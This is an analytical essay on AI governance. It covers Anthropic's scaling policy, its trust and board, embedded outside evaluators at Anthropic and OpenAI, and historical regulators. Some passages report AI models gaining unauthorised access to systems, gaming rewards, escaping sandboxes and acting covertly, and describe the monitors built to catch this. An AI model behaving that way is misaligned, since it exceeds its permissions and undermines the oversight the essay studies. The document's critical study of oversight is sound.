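Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards required for each. The version in force from May 2025 to February 2026 committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough for release. The officer also decided how to interpret the policy where its wording was unclear. The Institute of Internal Auditors counts anyone who sets limits as management, so by its test the officer was a manager responsible for safety rather than an independent checker.

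The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach of the policy that created a material risk of catastrophe. But the policy did not give the board control over the officer's pay or dismissal, a protection that safety staff at NASA and Boeing had also lacked.

Both people known to have held the post helped to build the models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held it first, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Kaplan knew the work very well, but he was judging models that his own colleagues had made. He also held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, because a higher share price also means larger donations.

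Staff could report a suspected breach to the officer anonymously and take complaints about the officer's conduct to a director. Anthropic revised these rules in February 2026, adding more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy (Anthropic, 2026). An engineer who isn't sure what she has seen may find an informal question more useful than a formal complaint. Anonymity protects her less if only a few people saw the test result she is reporting, because the report is easier to trace to her.

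In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed some breaches of its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, so the results may have understated what the models could do. Anthropic judged the danger minimal in every case, and its new policy extended the interval between tests to six months. It argued, reasonably, that rushing makes tests worse, but it was assessing the harm from its own breaches and setting its own new deadline.

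### Who sits on the trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Anthropic says this legal form permits directors to consider the public but makes them accountable only to shareholders. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. The trust has seats for five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares and serve one-year terms. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

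Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October 2026. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July and Stubbs in October. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Trustees don't have to be able to interpret test results themselves, but if they can't, they need someone independent who can.

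The fifth seat opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But the remaining trustees can now see that the company may hire them too, and the hope of such a job is a common cause of capture. A waiting period of a few years would largely remove that hope.

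### Which directors the trust appoints

The board has seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) used the company's charter and announcements to work out who elected each director before the planned sale of shares to the public.

| Elected by | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
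| Holders of preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat |

Directors appointed by the trust first became a majority when Narasimhan joined the board, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three trust-appointed directors and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the deciding vote in a tie, so for at least four months the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted management even if all three had agreed. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

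The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust appointed both men. Narasimhan is used to regulators who want evidence before a product goes on sale. But neither man trains AI models, and as with the directors in Aghion and Tirole's theory, their real authority is limited by the information they have.

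### What the trust cannot do

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, confirms that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's special share carries no other vote on ordinary shareholder business and no right to profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly.

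To stop a release that Amodei supported, the trustees would first have to hear of the danger. They would then have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them, and those directors would have to outvote the other three and order him to stop. The trustees could manage this over several months if he were running the company recklessly, but they would have very little time if the dispute were over a test result in the week before a launch.

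Other provisions give the trust earlier warning. The company must notify it before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops infers that this notice lets the trustees act through their directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Since April 2026 the safety policy has also entitled the trust to regular briefings. The trust may ask for an outside review of the reports in which Anthropic estimates the risk from its models, and it must approve the reviewers.

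These last powers may be the most useful, because they give the trustees a source of information other than management. They are also easier to take away than the trust's right to elect directors, which is part of the company's charter. These powers are set out in Anthropic's safety policy, and the company published eight versions of that policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026.

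### How investors could change the arrangement

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Trustees who want to keep their powers therefore have a reason not to quarrel with anyone who can assemble those votes. Before the prospectus appeared, loops complained that the trust agreement was still secret, as was a voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

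After the share sale, ordinary investors won't be able to do that alone, because a company owned by the founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share, so four of the seven can decide. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. Anthropic has therefore protected its safety decisions from impatient shareholders much better than from its founders.

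Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. It is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, which gives an executive a formal role in choosing directors even though the trust arrangement was meant to keep the board independent.

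Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the trust will have by far the most influence. A chief executive who didn't found the company would then answer to a board chosen mostly by outsiders. That may work as a check, but nobody has yet seen how the trustees behave when they disagree with management.

### The pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

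Under the rules at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. So the officer who would have had to enforce the pledge was also one of the two people responsible for proposing its removal. Anthropic's public log of the policy doesn't show how the directors voted or what the trust advised.

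Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The new policy therefore distinguishes between the total risk from AI and the marginal risk, which is the part that Anthropic's own models add. Suppose four companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and society could accept a total of 2%. The total is about 3.9%, and if one company stops, it falls only to about 3.0%. Each company can truthfully report that stopping alone wouldn't make the risk acceptable, so none of them stops, although any two could bring the total within the limit by stopping together.

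This is a good argument for an agreement between companies, which Anthropic says it wants. But every developer can make the same argument, so it gives little reason to trust a company that decides alone. The promise also lapses when a rival is close behind, which is when managers are under the most pressure to skip a safeguard. Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

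The old pledge also had a serious weakness in that, as with OpenAI's "Critical" level, much of the power lay with whoever interpreted the threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 added a requirement that both the board and the trust approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. Anthropic must also publish its estimates of total risk, so it could end up declaring the industry unacceptably dangerous while continuing to build. In April, after questions from readers, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which had always been true because a company doesn't need a policy to allow it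 to stop.

### The pause in training

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for a test. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment at an outside organisation gave them access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests.

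Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the response. The company halted outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly halted its own tests too. For several weeks it also stopped using higher-risk training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for succeeding. Engineers used the time to build software that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still awaited manual review.

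Anthropic presents the pause as a company decision. It doesn't say who ordered it or whether the officer, the board or the trust played any part, so we can't tell from the pause whether any of these checks worked. Nolan (2026) noted that OpenAI had taken a similar step weeks earlier. The two companies have very different arrangements but responded similarly to similar embarrassments, so the incidents probably explain the decisions better than the companies' structures do.

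Anthropic's decisions in the spring, before any public scandal, are better evidence. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. The people who had built those environments repaired them, and the company required a new certification before each one went back into use. This was a sensible way, on a small scale, to let builders choose the remedy and have someone else check it.

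That spring the security team also directed a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Nobody went back until their team had met fixed criteria. Specialists at Anthropic could evidently get other people's time, whereas Jan Leike's team at OpenAI had struggled to get chips.

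An experiment suggests that the work on training mattered. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found cheating easy. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. Training only on flawed environments exaggerates the effect, and the company ran the tests itself. Even so, the result supports the builders' claim that some of the most valuable safety work happens during training and can't be done by an auditor who sees only the finished model.

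The spring reforms also had gaps. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic had paid too little attention to tests at outside organisations, where the July breaches occurred. In a September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has planned a review by METR, an outside evaluation organisation.

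### How outside graders rate Anthropic's governance

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded nine companies in July. Anthropic came first overall, and the gap between it and OpenAI was widest in governance and accountability.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
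| Anthropic | B | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | F |

According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the index uses 37 indicators in six areas, and only four of the indicators concern governance. Fortune (2025) reported that for the previous edition, a panel of academics and governance experts read public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies. The 2026 edition also relied on public data and information from the companies.

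Graders working from such material can see that a company has a trust or a policy against retaliation, but not whether an officer has ever refused a launch. They also have more to reward when a company publishes more. The index came out before Anthropic disclosed its breaches. The grades are fair evidence that Anthropic has more written checks than its rivals, but weak evidence that its models are safer. Anthropic's D+ for existential safety, the same grade as OpenAI's, suggests that the panel didn't treat good governance as a substitute for a plan to control much more capable AI.

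### Integration or separate checks

Anthropic's safety officer supports Dean Ball's case for integrated safety work more than the case for a separate safety function, because a chief science officer who approves releases is about as integrated as a safety role can be. The record of 2026 also partly supports Ball, since the repairs to training were made by people involved in the work.

But those people had time to do it because someone stopped new features and froze the training environments, which most product managers couldn't or wouldn't order. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI partly over how to handle safety, apparently could. Their attitude may explain both the company's cautious decisions and its unusual structure, as with the careful banks that chose strong risk managers. Another company could copy the officer and the trust and still have executives who don't want to listen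 to them.

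## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outside evaluators who are free to publish their findings have some influence even when a company's executives don't want to listen. But they need to know what is happening inside the company, and outsiders seldom do. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but assess a company's models and practices from within, with nearly the same access as employees. The aim is to combine the builders' knowledge with independence from the company.

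### From visits to employee-like access

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for AI companies for years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and computing credits. By October 2025 METR had more access. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received unredacted internal documents, put written questions to the company and interviewed key employees, though an outside evaluator with this access still has to know what to ask for.

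In May 2026 Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether models deceive their developers, warned that without deeper access, outsiders might soon be unable to verify companies' claims about keeping control of their models. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer showed how hard such claims can be to verify. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, Reuters reported, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had refused the third visit, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set.

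On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

### The evaluators' own conditions

Neither phrase had an agreed meaning. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed one in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want no AI company to own or govern the evaluators, pay them according to their findings, or do other significant business with them. They also want each company to take in several such organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

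The signatories would give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators would publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. A company could remove information only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit. It couldn't punish evaluators for an unflattering result, and they couldn't lose their funding because of one.

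These conditions cover most of what makes any safety staff independent, including money, information and freedom to publish. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak promptly and directly to a company's board. At OpenAI, the committee that can halt a release could then learn of problems from evaluators as well as from the company's executives.

Several signatories, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, run organisations that evaluate models, so they would gain from a rule requiring every company to admit several evaluators. Their exception for intellectual property is also wider than it looks, because much of what an AI company knows about training a model is a trade secret, and an evaluator may need that knowledge to judge the model's risks.

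### The dispute over publication

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, but another account suggested that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

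Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

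OpenAI had recently agreed stricter terms with METR and Redwood. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. They found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. The pilot was probably useful to OpenAI's engineers, but it gave outsiders little they could check.

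The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's next model will arrive in half the usual time because of a new training method. Readers can't judge whether the conclusion is sound without knowing the method, which rivals would also want to know. An evaluator who moves between companies might also accidentally reveal a secret by asking a well-informed question.

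But some of the proposed remedies would make the evaluations worse. One of Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. An engineer is unlikely to describe a skipped test in front of someone who may repeat it to her manager. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. They would then depend on the goodwill of a single company and couldn't compare how two companies handle the same problem.

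### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

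METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Withholding customer data and privileged information is ordinary, but withholding the architecture could hide something relevant, since a model's design may affect how easily people can follow its reasoning.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic would therefore risk embarrassment if it used the categories to hide other information.

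METR is the only organisation with these rights. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public.

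Newcomers should arguably start on stricter terms, because they may misread what they see or handle secrets carelessly. But Anthropic decides who gets more freedom, and said it would consider giving SecureBio more after the current review. An organisation in that position has a reason to avoid annoying the company until it gets that freedom.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the four groups would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These include intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers.

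Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers and assess whether OpenAI would notice. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, though it will also publish some findings.

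The published terms are most detailed for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, code, data and training records |
| Talking to employees | As with a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
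| Who decides the conclusions | METR | Apollo |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within the training run, which gives it more freedom than Apollo in that respect. But OpenAI chose the run, and acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had written that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

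METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. OpenAI is also providing the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. These gifts are hard to avoid, since only the developer can supply an unreleased model. They would be a problem if an evaluator also came to depend on free tokens for its other research.

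### Whether OpenAI has a veto

According to Apollo's announcement of its terms with OpenAI, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Press coverage has described broader control. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI has the "final say on much of what is being investigated", and other outlets have described a veto.

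OpenAI therefore has no veto over Apollo's conclusions, but it has a lot of control over the evidence, both before and after Apollo sees it. It may withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and it selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Mother Jones reports that Transluce likewise has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.

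The ban on hiding unfavourable findings offers limited protection. Almost any damaging detail about how OpenAI trains a model is also confidential, so the company could usually cite confidentiality as its reason for removing it. Apollo's main protection is its right to tell readers that a redaction has weakened the evidence for a conclusion.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

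Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week to save computing power. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can publish it. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI might refuse because the engineer is mistaken, because the answer would reveal how the monitor works, or because the story is true and embarrassing. In each case, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule protects the company from rumours, and a careful evaluator would want to check the story anyway. But it also lets the company keep a true story from being published when the only evidence is an employee's memory.

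### Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four good organisations and deserves some credit for letting them in voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge. He hopes the first phase will lead to something closer to it.

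Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made similar criticisms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed to her to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's researchers must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

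OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assessments, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees.

Ahmad has a point about specific claims. An evaluator checking whether a training run rewarded deception needs the run's data much more than access to every message in the company. A narrow question is also easier to answer in four months. But an evaluator who examines only claims that the company has agreed to will miss dangers that neither side thought of and learn little about how managers respond to bad news. Altman's words suggested that evaluators would be able to look for such problems. Judging by the terms published so far, Mowshowitz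 is right that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, the three later said they worried that OpenAI was going back on its promise about embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same level of access as employees, and he called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

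The radio report gives no reason from OpenAI for the dismissals. Korbak's role doesn't show that his contact with evaluators contributed to his dismissal, and his later criticism of the agreements doesn't explain why he lost his job.

Even so, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder. An engineer who hears that the evaluators' main contact was dismissed may decide to tell them less, even if the dismissal had nothing to do with the contact's work with them. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the employees who speak to them. This is a serious gap, because an employee who quarrels with the company may lose her income, while an evaluator can usually return to her own organisation. OpenAI could reassure its staff by letting someone outside management, such as its board's safety committee, review the dismissal of anyone who has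 worked closely with evaluators.

### What METR published about Anthropic

The best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve comes from two METR reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed staff and studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

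An outsider would have struggled to find this acceleration. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that the pace hadn't really changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold, and that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing her own investigation, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been passed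 by the time of the report.

METR couldn't overrule Anthropic's interpretation of the threshold, but it could publish a different one based on the company's own data. An internal safety officer who disagreed with the chief executive might never have been able to publish that disagreement.

However, readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included METR's analysis of what might slow further progress, which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration could last. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

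Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would have given away commercial secrets and helped other developers go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. That could well be true, but the safety argument and the commercial interest favour the same redactions, so nobody outside can tell which mattered more.

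McCandlish also said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluations and had begun well before them. The difference matters because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November reports, whereas METR's new terms allow redactions only in narrow categories. The reports show that evaluators with deep access can find important things and disagree with a company in public, but they still leave open whether Anthropic will accept narrower redactions when a finding is inconvenient.

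### Six people and a very large company

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, thought the comparison counted against the arrangement. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined procedures. He expected the six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, because they would receive as many as an employee does.

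A hypothetical example shows how much a small team can miss. Six evaluators each read 50 randomly chosen records of an AI agent's work per day for 80 working days, or 24,000 records in all.

| Records that show serious misbehaviour | Chance that the team finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 21% |

If the company had 10 million records, the second case would mean about 100 serious incidents, and the team would probably find none of them. Real evaluators start with records that the company's monitors have flagged instead of choosing at random. This is much more efficient, but it makes them dependent on the monitors. METR's plan to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed is therefore a sensible use of a small team.

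Evaluators can also use AI to help with the reading. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they said the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If evaluators use a company's own models, they may also be relying on a model to report misbehaviour by a closely related one.

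Money seems to be a smaller constraint, at least for METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. At an assumed, generous cost of $500,000 a year per evaluator, that would pay for six-person teams at four companies for nearly six years. METR has other research to fund, and this total doesn't reflect the finances of smaller evaluators. But METR could probably afford more than six people at Anthropic if it could find them and the company admitted them.

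Outside evaluators also need the capacity to keep secrets safe. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information. An organisation that holds several companies' secrets will attract more serious attackers, so it may have to spend much of its new money on security.

### How evaluators could lose their independence

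METR runs on donations, and no AI company pays its staff, which protects it from the most obvious form of capture. But donors who fund research on the dangers of AI may hope for alarming results. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in July, which is a small sign that it doesn't just tell donors what they may want to hear.

Some of OpenAI's evaluators have closer ties to the company. Apollo worked with it on research into scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests the two organisations built for this and a training method they tried, which cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of cases. Few outsiders can know the subject better, but if OpenAI still uses these tests or this method, Apollo will partly be judging its own work.

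Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor, because its main audience is the staff whose models it studies. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an organisation that a company might buy has more to lose from criticising it harshly than one that could never be bought.

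The companies also choose their evaluators, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors before the experiment. Several evaluators could check each other's work, but OpenAI's four mostly examine different subjects, so the others may not notice when one makes an error. An inexpensive improvement would be for METR and Apollo to examine the same part of a training run separately and publish where they disagreed.

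The clearest sign of pressure comes from METR and Redwood, which told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had changed its structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. Their worry was realistic, because OpenAI had invited them and could decline to next time.

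## Governments, auditors, courts and customers as judges of safety and usefulness

METR and Redwood have to worry about whether an AI company will invite them back. A government inspector with a legal right of entry doesn't, but governments may still depend on the industry for taxes, jobs or a lead over China. Several American agencies have had to both promote and regulate the same industry, mostly with bad results.

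### Agencies that promoted what they policed

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and make sure the stations were safe. Its safety staff had no research budget of their own. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, controlled the money for safety experiments and gave priority to a new type of reactor. In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling, which keeps a reactor's core from melting if a pipe breaks, and engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to a separate agency.

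The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010, a presidential commission found that revenue had long taken priority over safety. The MMS also had too few staff who understood petroleum engineering, and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, had written many of the standards in the agency's rulebook. By October 2011 the department had divided the work among separate agencies for revenue, leasing and safety.

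The evidence that these double mandates did harm is stronger than the evidence that splitting them helped. Serious events at American reactors became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s under the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. But the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, four years after the NRC opened, and the commission that investigated thought some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the new agency. Many of the improvements came after that accident, when the NRC wrote new rules and the industry set up its own inspection body, so the split can't explain all of the progress.

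Offshore drilling raises the same difficulty. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the British government moved offshore safety from its energy department to the workplace safety regulator. It also began requiring each operator to make a written case that its platform was safe, so either change could explain a later improvement in safety.

A regulator can also stop promoting an industry but still depend on it for information. In 1996, Congress narrowed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation, but the agency still relied on Boeing's employees when it certified the 737 MAX.

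### The cost of delay

Critics of the NRC make the opposite complaint, that it has little reason to approve reactors quickly because people blame it for accidents but don't thank it for new power stations. If a delay keeps a coal plant running, the agency's figures don't include the deaths from the smoke. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, though high interest rates and weak demand explain much of that. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

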